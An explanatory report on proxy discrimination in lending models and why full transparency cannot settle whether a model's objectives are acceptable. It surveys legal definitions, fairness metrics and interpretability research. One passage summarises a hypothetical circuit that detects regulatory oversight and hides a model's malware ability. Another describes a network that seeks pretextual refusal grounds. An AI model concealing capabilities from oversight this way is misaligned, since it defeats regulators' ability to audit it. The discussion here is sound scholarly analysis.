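# Why full transparency about a model's features does not settle whether its objectives are acceptable

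## What a transparent model shows and what is meant by its objective

An automated decision system is transparent when people can see how it gets from the facts it is given to its output. Regulators, lawyers and computer scientists want transparency partly so they can judge whether a system does something it should not. Anti-discrimination law has long dealt with decision rules that anyone can read and that mention neither race nor sex, but that still sort people by race or sex. This happens when a rule uses a permitted fact, such as an address, that correlates with the forbidden one. Researchers are now learning to read the inner workings of neural networks, the learned systems behind modern AI, and some hope to read them as plainly as a printed rule. Even if they succeed, people may disagree about how much more they need to know before calling a system acceptable.

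### One scorecard, two worlds and two lenders

A lender receives 1,000 loan applications, 500 each from groups A and B. The law forbids lenders to decide by group. The town has two districts, with 400 of the A applicants and 100 of the B applicants living in the north, and the other 100 A applicants and 400 B applicants living in the south. The lender's one-line scorecard predicts a default rate of 18% in the north and 12% in the south, and anyone above 15% gets no loan.

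The model is about as transparent as a model can be. It has one input and one threshold, and a reader can follow every step for every applicant. The lender refuses all northerners and approves all southerners, which results in refusals for 80% of group A and 20% of group B. The card doesn't include those percentages, and calculating them requires knowing how many applicants from each group live in each region.

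The card also doesn't show why the north has more defaults. At least two worlds would produce the same figures. Default depends only on group in world 1 and only on district in world 2.

| | North (400 A, 100 B) | South (100 A, 400 B) |
|---|---|---|
| World 1: 20% of A and 10% of B default, wherever they live | 80 + 10 = 90 of 500, or 18% | 20 + 40 = 60 of 500, or 12% |
| World 2: 18% of northerners and 12% of southerners default, whatever their group | 72 + 18 = 90 of 500, or 18% | 12 + 48 = 60 of 500, or 12% |

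A lender that records only district and repayment sees 90 defaults in the north and 60 in the south in both worlds, so it arrives at the same card. But the card's effects differ. If default depends on group, living in the north does not affect repayment, and district predicts default only because it is correlated with group. The lender refuses the 100 northern B applicants, who default at 10%, well below the threshold, and accepts the 100 southern A applicants, who default at 20%. If default depends on district, everyone the lender refuses has an 18% risk, everyone it accepts has a 12% risk, and knowing an applicant's group would not improve the prediction.

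Suppose people moved house until each district held 250 people from each group. If default depends on group, the default rate would become 15% in both districts, and the card would no longer help predict who defaults. If something about the north itself causes default, perhaps a failing employer, the rates would stay at 18% and 12%. Someone studying the card could not tell which would happen.

*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) describes a similar but more mathematical pair of scenarios. Write a person's group as g and the outcome as y, each either +1 or −1. In the first scenario, the outcome depends directly on group, and y equals +1 with probability 1/(1 + e^(−2g)), which is about 88% for one group and 12% for the other. The lender also sees a piece of financial history h, which is y plus random noise. The most accurate score is then g + h,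 so it adds points for group, or for a stand-in such as the language an applicant speaks at home. In the second scenario, the outcome depends only on wealth w, with y equal to +1 with probability 1/(1 + e^(−2w)), and the groups differ in wealth. The most accurate score is then w. Hardt and colleagues chose the distribution of wealth so that score, group and outcome have the same joint statistics in both scenarios. Any test that uses only those three quantities must therefore pass both scores or fail both, although the first looks like profiling and the second like ordinary lending.

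Their result is about tests that treat the model as a black box, and seeing its inputs would help. A reader would notice that one score uses home language and the other uses wealth. Seeing the inputs doesn't help in this way with the district card, because the same input appears in both worlds. The district worlds are easier to tell apart with data, though. In a table of defaults by group and district, northern B applicants default at 10% in one world and 18% in the other. But the table describes the town rather than the model, and the lender may never have collected that data.

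Suppose two lenders use the card. One, the repayment lender, kept district because it separated good borrowers from bad in the lender's old loans better than anything else on file. The other, the exclusion lender, wanted fewer customers from group A, knew that it could not ask about group, and picked district because of who lives in the north. Their cards are identical, and each lender could be operating in either world.

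### The legal terms

A protected attribute is a trait that certain decisions may not legally be based on. For lending in the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) lists race, color, religion, national origin, sex, marital status and age, along with income from public assistance and the good-faith exercise of consumer credit rights. A rule or variable is facially neutral if it does not mention a protected attribute. The district card is facially neutral.

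Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected attribute, and is similar to direct discrimination in EU and UK law. Disparate impact means that a neutral practice burdens a protected group disproportionately without sufficient justification, and is similar to indirect discrimination. The exclusion lender, unlike the repayment lender, could face a claim of disparate treatment. But the repayment lender's refusal rates of 80% and 20% show the sort of gap that disparate-impact claims start from. The question would then be whether the lender can justify using district.

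US federal lending law currently distinguishes lenders by their intentions. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes the regulations under ECOA, changed them in *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026). The new official commentary allows a lender to use facially neutral criteria unless they function as proxies (stand-ins) for protected characteristics, "designed or applied with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging" people on that basis. The legal outlet Financial Services Perspectives (2026) therefore warns creditors that adopting neutral criteria as proxies still counts as intentional disparate treatment. So, as the CFPB reads the law, the exclusion lender breaks it and the repayment lender, with an identical card, does not.

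The same rule removed the "effects test", the regulation's name for disparate impact. The change took effect on July 21, 2026, and it is unclear whether courts will agree with the agency, according to *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026), a guide from the law firm Greenberg Traurig. On October 29, the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued to overturn the change, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), a press release from one of the organizations representing them. It was the second such suit, going by Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*. Plaintiffs can still bring disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act and state law.

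On July 20, the regulation allowed a challenge to the repayment lender's card based on its effects alone. The card, the town and the lender's reasons were the same the next day, but in the CFPB's view, ECOA did not allow such a challenge.

### Three things people call an objective

When people ask whether a system's objective is acceptable, they may have any of three things in mind.

The training target is the quantity a model learns to predict or maximize. For the scorecard, the target is default, which needs an exact definition. In the credit data that Hardt and colleagues analyzed, a person was in default after failing to pay a debt on at least one account for at least 90 days within an 18-to-24-month period.

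The learned goal is what a trained model steers towards, and it may differ from the training target. Training rewards a model for doing well on the examples it meets, and more than one internal strategy can do well on those. For example, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) mentions image classifiers that recognize fish partly by the fingers of the anglers holding them. The training target was to identify the fish, but the models came to rely partly on fingers because they usually appeared with fish in the photographs. Such a classifier hardly has a goal, but in a system that plans and acts, a similar mismatch could affect what the system pursues.

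The deployer's purpose is the reason a person or institution builds or uses the model as it does. People hold this purpose, and they may not have written it down.

The European Commission's non-binding *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) make a similar division. They distinguish explicit objectives, which a developer encodes directly (for instance as a cost function for the system to minimize), from implicit ones, which an observer may deduce from the system's behavior and which may arise from its training data. Both kinds are internal to the system, and the guidelines contrast them with the "intended purpose", the use for which the provider intends the system. In their example, a company's virtual assistant might have the objective of answering questions about a set of documents accurately, while its intended purpose is to help a certain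 department with its work. These categories match the three senses above closely but not perfectly. An intended purpose is an official use, and the exclusion lender's official use would presumably be "assessing credit risk", just like its competitor's.

Both lenders' scorecards have the same training target, and neither has a learned goal in any useful sense, since a line of arithmetic does not pursue a goal. Saying that a card's objective is "to predict default" is correct for both, but it leaves out the difference between them that matters most under the CFPB's rule.

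### Reading a neural network

An input variable is a fact about a case that a model receives. The card has only one, district. A neural network also has internal features. Each layer of the network processes the data and produces a long list of numbers, called activations. An internal feature is a pattern in those numbers that stands for something a person can name.

The word "feature" often causes confusion because it has several uses. Hardt and colleagues use it for inputs. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that interpretability researchers use it sometimes for a component inside a network and sometimes for the property of the input to which the component corresponds, such as a curve or the Golden Gate Bridge. Philosophers call the component the vehicle of a representation and the property its content. The distinction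 will matter for protected attributes, because we can ask whether a network represents race, which is a question about content, and also which pattern in the network represents it, which is a question about vehicles.

Mechanistic interpretability explains a network's behavior in terms of its internal features and the computations that link them. For Sharkey and colleagues, understanding a network means being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behavior, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve some other practical goal, such as controlling it.

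Researchers began by studying single neurons, but a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so they now look for directions in activation space. This space has one axis for each neuron in a layer, and the layer's state at any moment is a point in it. A widely used hypothesis is that many concepts correspond to directions in this space, and that the further the point lies along a direction, the more strongly the concept is present. If so, a network could represent more concepts than it has neurons, provided that only a few are active at once.

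To find such directions without knowing in advance what to look for, researchers use a sparse autoencoder, a small second network trained to rebuild a layer's activations from a long list of candidate features while using only a few at a time. People or other models then look at the inputs on which each candidate is active and try to name it. These names rest on correlations, which may mislead, so researchers intervene to find out what a feature does. In ablation, they delete a component's activity and watch what changes in the output. In steering, they add activity along a direction and see whether the behavior shifts as expected.

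These methods were far from complete when Sharkey and colleagues reviewed them in January 2025. In one experiment they describe, researchers replaced some activations in the large language model GPT-4 with reconstructions from a sparse autoencoder that had 16 million candidate features. The patched model predicted text about as well as one trained with a tenth of GPT-4's computing power, which suggests that the reconstructions missed a lot. Sharkey and colleagues also note that sparse autoencoders describe activations, while the mechanisms that produce them need further analysis. Researchers have explained some small networks more thoroughly. For instance, they found that one trained on modular addition (the arithmetic of clock faces) used a method based on Fourier transforms, where a person would carry digits.

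This report assumes, for the sake of argument, that the field has achieved its goal of full transparency, meaning that people know and understand every input, weight, internal feature and causal step of a model. The district card already meets that standard. If judging a fully transparent model still requires other information, better tools for looking inside the model will not supply it.

### The argument, and a serious doubt about it

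The thesis runs as follows:

1. The same complete description of a model can be true in worlds that differ in why its variables predict the target and whom its decisions burden, and can be true of models that people use for different purposes.
2. On many norms that people hold, and that legislatures have enacted, at least one of these differences affects whether the use of the model is acceptable.
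3. So, on those norms, a complete description yields a verdict only together with further facts about the world and the deployer.
4. Which facts count, and for how much, depends on the norm, and no description of a model or of a town supplies one.

The district card establishes the first step. The change in the regulation illustrates the last step, because it changed the card's legal status overnight without changing anything about the card itself.

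A critic should challenge the second step, because it fails under some norms. If the only requirement were that a lender must not feed the protected attribute into its model, reading the card would be enough. Group is not an input, so the card passes in both worlds and for both lenders. This norm is simple to check, but Hardt and colleagues, who call it "fairness through unawareness", consider it ineffective because other inputs can reveal the missing attribute. Tschantz (2022), in *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, reports that it has little support for the same reason. Tschantz is also careful about the last step of the argument. His paper analyzes associations, causes and effects, but leaves it to domain experts, democratic processes or public opinion to decide which attributes should be off limits.

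Full transparency settles some questions that statistics cannot. *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* (2021) gives the example of a university's admission decisions. Nobody can tell from the decisions, the applicants' genders and their test scores alone whether gender directly influenced the outcome, because different causal structures can produce the same data. Anyone with full access to the admission model can check whether it uses gender, which might resolve a dispute over that question. But this access reveals only the causal steps inside the model, and some of the causes of the outcome lie outside it.

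*Implementing Causal Perception* (Álvarez, 2026) shows how much a verdict can depend on the outside part. One standard it discusses, counterfactual fairness, requires a prediction to be the same as it would have been had the person belonged to a different group. Two observers might apply this standard to an A applicant from the north district. One believes that her group shaped where she lives, perhaps through her family's history, and concludes that as a member of B she would probably live in the south and have her loan. The other believes that she would live on the same street either way, and concludes that nothing would change. Both have read the card correctly, but they reach different verdicts because they disagree about the town, as Álvarez's analysis would predict.

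The scorecard may also make the argument look easier than it is. A one-line card has no aims, so any aim must come from the lender. A more capable system might have learned goals, and a complete description would by definition include them. Suppose the exclusion lender replaces its card with a neural network, and researchers find inside it a feature for group A, a step that searches for respectable-looking grounds for refusal, and a goal of keeping group A's share of loans down. Most people would condemn that network without needing to see a map of the town. As people hand more decisions to AI systems, more of the lender's aims and reasoning may end up in the model, where researchers could find them.

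Williams and colleagues write that one major hope for mechanistic interpretability is that it will detect unsafe or misaligned processing that does not show in a model's behavior. They doubt that detection is enough, and they imagine three circuits (groups of connected components) that all conceal information. One detects regulatory oversight and hides the model's ability to write malware. Another withholds the home addresses of public figures. The third responds to a user's report of sharp chest pain by withholding a diagnosis and sending the user to emergency care. Williams and colleagues argue that interpretability methods might flag all three as the same deceptive mechanism, and that developers need ethical frameworks to see that only the malware circuit should be removed.

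A defender of transparency can reasonably reply that the description already shows how these circuits differ, including what triggers each one, what it hides and from whom. Someone who had read all of that would still need a norm to condemn the malware circuit, but almost nobody disputes that norm. If most of the goals people worry about in AI systems are like that, then the thesis is correct but makes little practical difference, because almost everyone would agree on whether a goal is acceptable once they could see it.

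## How permitted variables stand in for forbidden ones

Most people would immediately condemn a lender's goal of keeping down group A's share of loans. A weight on a permitted variable such as "district" is harder to judge, because someone who opens the lender's model can see the weight but still has to work out why it is there. A proxy is a variable or internal feature that stands in for another attribute, but lawyers, computer scientists and philosophers disagree about what "stands in for" means. The answer can decide a case, because EU law generally allows no defense of objective justification for direct discrimination, and *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues, 2024) discusses the view that some algorithmic decisions fall into that category.

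### Why deleting an attribute leaves its influence behind

A lender that wants to obey the law might delete the group column from its records of old loans and train a model on the rest. Training adjusts the weights on the remaining variables until the predictions match what borrowers did as closely as possible. Any variable that improves the predictions gets some weight, whatever the reason it helps. If members of group A default more often and mostly live in the north, more northern loans went bad, and the model will predict better if it treats northerners as riskier. The weight on district then includes part of the effect of group.

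Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias, and a short formula gives its size. Let D be 1 for northerners and 0 for southerners, and let G be 1 for members of group A and 0 for members of group B. Suppose that the chance of default is

a + b·D + c·G

Here b is the difference that district makes among people of the same group, and c is the difference that group makes among people in the same district. If the lender leaves out G and fits default to district alone, the weight on district will be

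b + c·d

where d is A's share of the north minus A's share of the south. In the lender's town, that is 80% minus 20%, or 0.6.

In world 1, where only group affects default, b is 0 and c is 0.10, so the weight on district is 0.10 × 0.6 = 0.06. In world 2, where only district affects default, b is 0.06 and c is 0, so the weight is again 0.06. This is the six-point gap on the card between 18% and 12%. Mixed worlds can produce the same weight. If b is 0.03 and c is 0.05, the weight is 0.03 + 0.05 × 0.6 = 0.06, and half of it comes from group. Real towns are probably closer to this mixture than to either pure case.

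Anyone with the right data can undo the omission by refitting the model with group included. The weight on district then falls to zero in world 1, stays at 0.06 in world 2 and drops to 0.03 in the mixed world. *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions* (Fagan, 2025) gives a similar example, in which a bank is barred from using marital status but predicts default perfectly from whether applicants have changed their last name and how many joint bank accounts they have. When a statistician adds marital status to the model, marital status explains everything and the other two variables explain nothing.

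This test requires knowing the group of each past borrower, which no description of the card contains. It also requires people who live apart from most of their group, since only the 100 northern members of B and the 100 southern members of A can show whether district or group explains the defaults. A completely segregated town would have no such people, and no amount of repayment data could separate the two explanations. Even here, the lender would have to distinguish roughly 10 defaults from 18 among the northern members of B, so chance could mislead it. Once it adopts the card, it stops lending in the north and gathers no new evidence about northerners.

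Tschantz, who traces this way of thinking about proxies back to a report by the US Federal Trade Commission, warns that some training methods spread weight over every useful variable. If two variables predict the outcome equally well, ridge regression, a common method that penalizes large weights, gives each a weight of 0.5, although either alone would get a weight of 1. Two auditors who started with different variables would each conclude that their own was a proxy for the other's, and they would need to know something about the subject to decide who was right.

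### Useful because of whom it picks out

Prince and Schwarcz (2020) build a legal definition on the same idea in *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data*. They define proxy discrimination as disparate impact in which the neutral practice is useful to the discriminator at least partly because it falls more heavily on the protected group.

A firm can meet this condition on purpose. Prince and Schwarcz's standard example is redlining, in which financial firms refused to serve predominantly African American areas. This was useful to the firms because it let them refuse Black customers without saying so. But a firm can also meet the condition without knowing it, if membership in the protected group predicts something the firm legitimately wants to know.

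Prince and Schwarcz illustrate unintentional proxy discrimination with a life insurer whose AI charges more to members of a particular Facebook group. The group campaigns for African Americans to have better access to genetic testing for BRCA variants, which greatly raise the risk of certain cancers. Membership predicts claims because people with a family history of these cancers are more likely to join. So the insurer is using membership as a proxy for genetic risk, even if nobody at the company has noticed. (US federal law bars health insurers and employers from discriminating on genetic information, but the rules for life insurers vary by state.) The higher prices also fall mostly on African Americans, but Prince and Schwarcz don't think the insurer is using membership as a proxy for race. Adding genetic risk to the model would probably stop membership from predicting claims, whereas adding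 race would leave it as predictive as before, assuming that things like income and access to healthcare explain any racial differences in life expectancy.

A variable can therefore have a disparate impact on two groups but be a proxy for only one of them. The repayment lender, which chose district for its accuracy, commits unintentional proxy discrimination in world 1, because district is useful there only because it separates A from B. In world 2, its refusals affect A just as heavily, but this is disparate impact without proxy discrimination, since district would predict default equally well if both groups lived all over town. The exclusion lender, which chose district to avoid A, commits intentional proxy discrimination in both worlds.

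Prince and Schwarcz consider the unintentional form almost inevitable in AI systems, but only where the forbidden trait carries information that the system can't get more directly from permitted data. Suppose members of A default more often in world 1 entirely because their wages are lower. A lender that recorded wages could drop district without losing accuracy. A lender that didn't record wages could drop district too, but training would then put weight on whatever else correlated with group, and Prince and Schwarcz expect these replacements to be less intuitive and so harder for people to spot.

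One remedy they consider is requiring firms to use statistical models that isolate the predictive power of permitted variables. Fagan describes a version by Pope and Sydnor, in which the modeler trains on all the variables, including the protected attribute, and then removes that attribute's contribution before making predictions. The lender therefore has to collect data on group membership in order to stop relying on it. This method would give every applicant the same score in world 1 but leave the six-point gap between the districts in world 2.

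### Seven relations between a proxy and its target

Other writers use "proxy" more loosely or more strictly than Prince and Schwarcz. Tschantz sorts their definitions by the relations they involve among the proxy, the attribute it targets and the model's output. The table applies these definitions to the repayment lender.

| Relation | What it means for the card | World 1 | World 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
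| Capacity | District reveals group | Yes | Yes |
| Proxy use | District changes the decision | Yes | Yes |
| Target unused | Group does not enter the decision directly | Yes | Yes |
| Bottom-line impact | Decisions differ by group | Yes | Yes |
| Consequential use | The use of district causes that difference | Yes | Yes |
| Substitution | Leaving out group causes the use of district | Yes | No |
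| Capacity-induced use | District's power to reveal group causes its use | Yes | No |

The card alone is enough to establish proxy use and to see that group is not an input. To establish capacity, impact and consequential use, a reader also needs to know who lives where. Only substitution and capacity-induced use differ between the two worlds, and both depend on how the card came about. For the exclusion lender, both would hold in either world, since it used district because it couldn't ask about group.

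A variable's capacity to act as a proxy depends on the population. Tschantz imagines a hiring tool that a company markets worldwide. It uses a variable that has no correlation with the protected attribute in the world as a whole, a strong one in the United States, none in Georgia and a strong one in Atlanta, where most of the tool's users are. Someone has to decide which population counts before anyone can say whether the variable is a proxy. Capacity also depends on the model's other inputs. The language that people speak at home predicts whether they are immigrants much better when the model also has their country of residence.

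Tschantz thinks the term "proxy discrimination" becomes more fitting as more of the relations hold and as they hold more strongly, but he finds no firm cutoffs and doesn't choose a single definition. He argues that researchers who try to define it precisely and eliminate it will end up with a concept that either is artificially narrow or rules out nearly all classification.

### Looking for proxies inside the model

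*Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2017) tries to define proxy use precisely, and its method shows what access to a model's workings can add. The method treats the model as a program and splits it into an intermediate computation and the rest of the program, which takes the result as an input. A program has "proxy use" of race if one of its intermediate results is closely associated with race and influences the output.

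They measure both properties. Write X for the intermediate result, Z for the protected attribute and H for entropy, the amount of uncertainty in bits. H(X|Z) is then the uncertainty about X that remains for someone who knows Z. The strength of the association is

1 − (H(X|Z) + H(Z|X)) / H(X,Z)

which is 0 when X and Z are independent and 1 when each reveals the other completely. Influence is the chance that the output changes if someone swaps one random person's intermediate result for another's. For the district card, the association is 0.16 and the influence is 0.5, because a random swap changes the district half the time. Both figures are the same in worlds 1 and 2.

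Inspecting a decision-maker's program is useful when the decision-maker has hidden how it decides. In one example, a bank uses zip codes to infer race and offers loans to white applicants. To hide the pattern, it also offers loans to people who have shown little interest in borrowing and will probably decline, so its offers show no association with race. A second bank uses a set of zip codes unrelated to race, and its offers show no association either. An outsider who saw only applicants and decisions would struggle to tell the banks apart, but someone who could read the programs and knew who lived in each zip code would find that only the first bank sorts applicants by race.

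Datta and colleagues also tested the method on a standard dataset of about 48,000 real people. They deleted gender and trained a decision tree to predict who earned more than $50,000, as a bank might when deciding on loans. The tree's first split used relationship status, whose possible values included "husband" and "wife", so that column still carried information about gender. They then repaired the tree by replacing parts of it with constants until no step exceeded their chosen limits for both association and influence.

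In a Japanese credit dataset, again with gender removed, the first split was on joblessness. Its association with gender was 0.020, compared with 0.005 for the model as a whole. Datta and colleagues suggest that using joblessness might be excusable, because it bears on whether someone can repay. They leave such questions to what they call a normative judgment oracle, which classifies each instance of proxy use as appropriate or inappropriate. Under their definition, a program exhibits proxy discrimination only if the oracle rejects at least one instance. They assume that the oracle exists, and say that its ethical judgments require input from human experts. So even with full access to the program and the population's data, applying the definition requires someone's judgment.

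A proxy may also be spread across many inputs, none of which looks suspicious. *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models* (Yeom, Datta and Fredrikson, 2018) adapted the definition to models that add up weighted inputs. It counts any partial sum as a possible proxy, including one that takes only a fraction of an input's contribution. It measures the partial sum's association with the protected attribute by their squared correlation, and its influence by its variance relative to that of the whole prediction.

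Researchers trained a model to predict violent crime rates in 1,994 American communities from 90 social and economic variables, after removing those that measured race directly. The input most closely associated with race had a squared correlation of 0.73 with it, but a combination of 58 inputs reached 0.85. The variance of that combination was about a third of the variance of the model's predictions. Exempting any one variable made little difference, because others could take its place. Someone checking the inputs one at a time would have underestimated how much information about race the model had.

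By contrast, Yeom and colleagues found only weak proxies for race when they studied a list that Chicago's police used to assess who was likely to be involved in a shooting. They had no direct access to the model behind the list, so they built a linear approximation that explained about 80% of the variation in its scores. When they exempted gang membership, because it plausibly causes involvement in violence, the strongest remaining proxy had a squared correlation with race below 0.033. That exemption rests on a claim about what causes violence in Chicago and a view about what the police may take into account, neither of which is in the model's weights.

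### Why correlation and influence condemn too much

Without an oracle or an exemption, definitions based on correlation and influence cover cases that hardly anyone would call discrimination. Tschantz gives the example of a model that uses a test for the sickle hemoglobin gene variant to predict who will develop sickle cell anemia. The variant is associated with race, so the test result reveals something about race, and it also influences the prediction. But however strong the association, it would be odd to call the result a proxy for race, and odder still to call its use proxy discrimination, since the model uses the result because the variant causes the disease.

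The refitting test gets this case right, since adding race to the model should leave the weight on the gene test unchanged, as it does the weight on district in world 2. Tschantz also mentions a definition by Kraemer and colleagues, under which a variable is a proxy for an attribute only if the attribute is more strongly associated with the outcome than the variable is. The gene test does not meet this condition, because the variant predicts the disease far better than race does. District meets it in world 1, where default rates differ by 10 percentage points between the groups and by 6 between the districts. It does not meet it in world 2, where the difference between the groups is 3.6 points and the difference between the districts is still 6.

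Datta and colleagues' definition avoids some false alarms because it requires the intermediate result and the protected attribute to predict each other. Race is a poor predictor of who carries the sickle variant, for example, even if the variant is a fair predictor of race. But Tschantz gives an example of a false alarm under this definition too. Suppose a gym has separate locker rooms for men and women, and a model predicts which exit customers will want to use. A customer's sex and locker room each reveal the other, and the locker room influences the prediction. The model would therefore meet the formal definition of proxy use, even though it is harmless to use the locker room to predict which exit is nearest.

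A lender might put the sickle-cell result into a credit model and find that it improved the predictions. The result would reveal exactly as much about race as it does in the clinic, and it could influence the output as much. Most people would want to know what a blood disorder has to do with repaying a loan, and would suspect that the lender was measuring race. In the clinic, by contrast, there is a good explanation of why the test predicts the outcome.

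### Choosing which effects of group to accept

Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017), in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, make that sort of answer part of the definition. They start from a causal graph, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. The descendants of a protected attribute are all the variables reachable from it by following the arrows.

"Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning" opens with a well-known dispute about admissions at Berkeley. The university admitted a smaller share of women than of men overall, but women had applied to more competitive departments, and after adjusting for department they had a slightly higher acceptance rate. In a causal graph of the case, an arrow runs from gender to choice of department, and another from choice of department to admission. Whether the overall gap is discriminatory depends on whether one accepts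 gender's influence on the choice of department as non-discriminatory. People who accept it can label the choice of department a "resolving variable". A decision shows unresolved discrimination if some path of arrows leads to it from the protected attribute, here gender, without passing through a resolving variable.

Kilbertus and colleagues similarly define a proxy as any descendant of the protected attribute that people decide to call one. They expect people to choose clearly defined variables that are correlated with the attribute and that people think should not affect the prediction. In their terms, a skeptic suspects every path from the attribute to the decision unless a resolving variable justifies it, while someone with the benevolent viewpoint allows every path unless it runs through a proxy.

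If group influences where people in the lender's town live, there is a path from group through district to the lender's decision. A skeptic who hasn't accepted district as a resolving variable will object to the card, and a benevolent observer who hasn't labeled district a proxy will not. The path is the same in both worlds. The worlds differ in whether an arrow runs from district to default, but the definitions don't mention default. People could treat that arrow as a reason to accept district in world 2, but the mathematics doesn't require it. *The Algorithmic Racial Proxy* (Gamal, 2026) surveys the definitions of a racial proxy that judges, statisticians and critical race scholars have used, and also raises the question of who gets to choose. According to California Law Review's podcast *Source Collect*, on which Gamal discussed the article, it starts from the observation that developers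 often leave out both race and its proxies, so in effect they decide what counts as a proxy.

Once people have chosen the labels, Kilbertus and colleagues can define compliance exactly. A predictor is free of discrimination by a given proxy if changing the proxy's value, along with everything that change affects, would leave the distribution of predictions the same. This can require more than deleting the proxy. Suppose living in the north lowers people's credit scores by 20 points, perhaps because the local branches report late payments more strictly. If a lender deletes district but ranks applicants by credit score, district still affects the ranking. To cancel the effect, the lender has to put district back and add 20 points for northerners. Any influence that group has on credit scores by other routes remains, and the benevolent viewpoint permits it.

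They also prove that, even when people have agreed on the resolving variables, no test based only on the joint distribution of the attribute, the other variables, the outcome and the prediction can determine in general whether an optimal predictor shows unresolved discrimination. The proof reuses the two scenarios of Hardt and colleagues, in which different causal structures produce identical statistics.

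Tschantz has a reservation about requiring a proxy to be caused, directly or indirectly, by its target. He notes that Walmart has used willingness to gather shopping carts to screen for workers with low healthcare costs. Both depend on good health, and neither causes the other. Most people would call willingness to gather carts a proxy for low healthcare costs, but the causal definition excludes it.

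### Two proposals for a measurable limit

Regulators would have an easier job if they could calculate a number and compare it with a limit. Swisher (2026), in *Classifying and Countering AI Proxy Discrimination*, proposes that the law should presume discrimination whenever the mutual information between a model's decisions and a protected attribute exceeds a threshold. Mutual information is the amount by which learning one fact reduces uncertainty about another. With two groups of equal size and two possible decisions, it ranges from 0 bits, if the decisions reveal nothing about group, to 1 bit, if they reveal it completely. The formula is

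I(X;Y) = Σ p(x,y) · log₂[ p(x,y) / (p(x)·p(y)) ]

where the sum runs over every combination of group x and decision y. In the lender's town, 40% of applicants are northern members of A, 10% are northern members of B, 10% are southern members of A and 40% are southern members of B. Each group makes up half of the applicants, as does each district, so p(x)·p(y) is always 0.25. The mutual information of district and group is therefore

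2 × 0.4 × log₂(0.4/0.25) + 2 × 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.25) ≈ 0.278 bits

The lender refuses all the northerners and no one else, so its decisions carry the same 0.278 bits of information about group. Swisher's example has the same proportions. In it, a hiring model recommends 400 of 500 white applicants and 100 of 500 Black applicants. He suggests 0.1 bits as a possible ceiling, and the lender's 0.278 bits is well above that.

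The calculation doesn't use default or the lender's reasons, so the answer is 0.278 bits in both worlds and for both lenders. In Tschantz's terms, Swisher's test measures bottom-line impact. It can't show whether the lender uses district because district reveals group, which is what Prince and Schwarcz mean by proxy discrimination.

Swisher might reply that this is an advantage. He thinks that arguments about whether a variable is a proxy tend to get stuck on contested judgments, and his test doesn't require anyone to single out a variable. The test also creates only a presumption. Under the rule he proposes for designing systems, a firm that exceeds the ceiling can still try to show that it has a compelling interest and that a less discriminatory design would not serve it. This seems a reasonable way to decide which models deserve scrutiny, but it postpones the question of why a variable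 predicts the outcome until the firm has to justify itself.

The ceiling of 0.1 bits is also more lenient than it sounds. A lender that approved 340 of 500 applicants from B and 160 of 500 from A would score about 0.096 bits and pass, even though A's approval rate would be 47% of B's. The four-fifths rule, a US guideline for employment tests, treats a rate below 80% as evidence of disparate impact. Rare decisions also have little effect on the score. A lender that refused ten applicants because they belonged to A, and approved the other 990, would score about 0.01 bits. Swisher says that regulators could adjust the threshold with experience, but no threshold that tolerates ordinary disparities would catch those ten refusals.

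Fagan would compare models with each other instead of holding each to a fixed limit. If two models achieve a lawful goal equally well, the decision-maker should use the one with the "weakest total proxy power". In his example, a model based on traces of online behavior and another based on credit score, income and age predict repayment with the same accuracy. Race indirectly explains 5% of the variation in repayment in the first and 8% in the second, so a lender should prefer the first. The rule is hard to dispute in its simplest application, which is to remove a proxy when doing so does not reduce accuracy.

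He offers two ways to calculate proxy power, and they give different results on the scorecard. The first multiplies each variable's correlation with the protected attribute by its importance for the prediction, then adds up the results. District has a correlation of 0.6 with group and explains 0.7% of the variation in default in both worlds, so the product is the same in both. The second adds the protected attribute to the model and measures how much more of the outcome the model explains. Adding group raises the explained variation from 0.7% to 2.0% in world 1 but doesn't change it in world 2, so this method distinguishes the worlds, which Swisher's measure couldn't.

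But the alternative has a serious flaw. If the town in world 1 became more segregated, with 450 members of each group on their own side, district would be a better stand-in for group. It would explain 1.3% of the variation by itself, leaving only 0.7 percentage points for group to add, so district's measured proxy power would fall from 1.3 points to 0.7. With complete segregation, group would add nothing, and the measure would give a perfect proxy a score of zero. The same problem arises with Fagan's bank, where last names and joint accounts already explain everything before anyone adds marital status. Fagan does warn that the product can be inaccurate and that the alternative's usefulness depends on context, and he suggests that lawmakers develop caps on proxy power over time.

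Fagan's rule also depends on which other models are available. If district is the only predictor the lender has, the card passes in both worlds because there is no alternative. If someone discovers an equally accurate predictor with a weaker link to group, the lender must give up the card, even though neither the card nor the town has changed. Fagan acknowledges that his test applies to means and assumes the goal is lawful. He writes that judging whether a goal is reasonable takes no great technical effort, because it "is a moral decision".

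### What it takes for one thing to represent another

In *The Hard Proxy Problem*, Johnson (2024) argues that much of this work asks how to find or limit proxies without first establishing what makes it true that an algorithm with access only to neutral variables is using them as proxies for a protected class, and so deciding on the basis of that class. The talk became an article in *Philosophical Studies* the following year.

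Johnson argues that correlation with a protected attribute is not enough to make a variable a proxy. In the sickle-cell and locker-room cases, the variable reveals a protected attribute, but that attribute has no real part in explaining the prediction. Johnson rejects accounts based on conscious intention too. The repayment lender in world 1 refuses northerners only because so many of them belong to group A, yet it has no intention concerning A, and a line of arithmetic has no intentions at all. Such accounts can also count variables as proxies when they shouldn't. Tschantz remarks that if beliefs are enough, "bigots get to think proxies into existence". For example, if the exclusion lender wrongly believed that people with long surnames belonged to A and refused them for that reason, surname length would count as a proxy even though it revealed nothing about membership in A.

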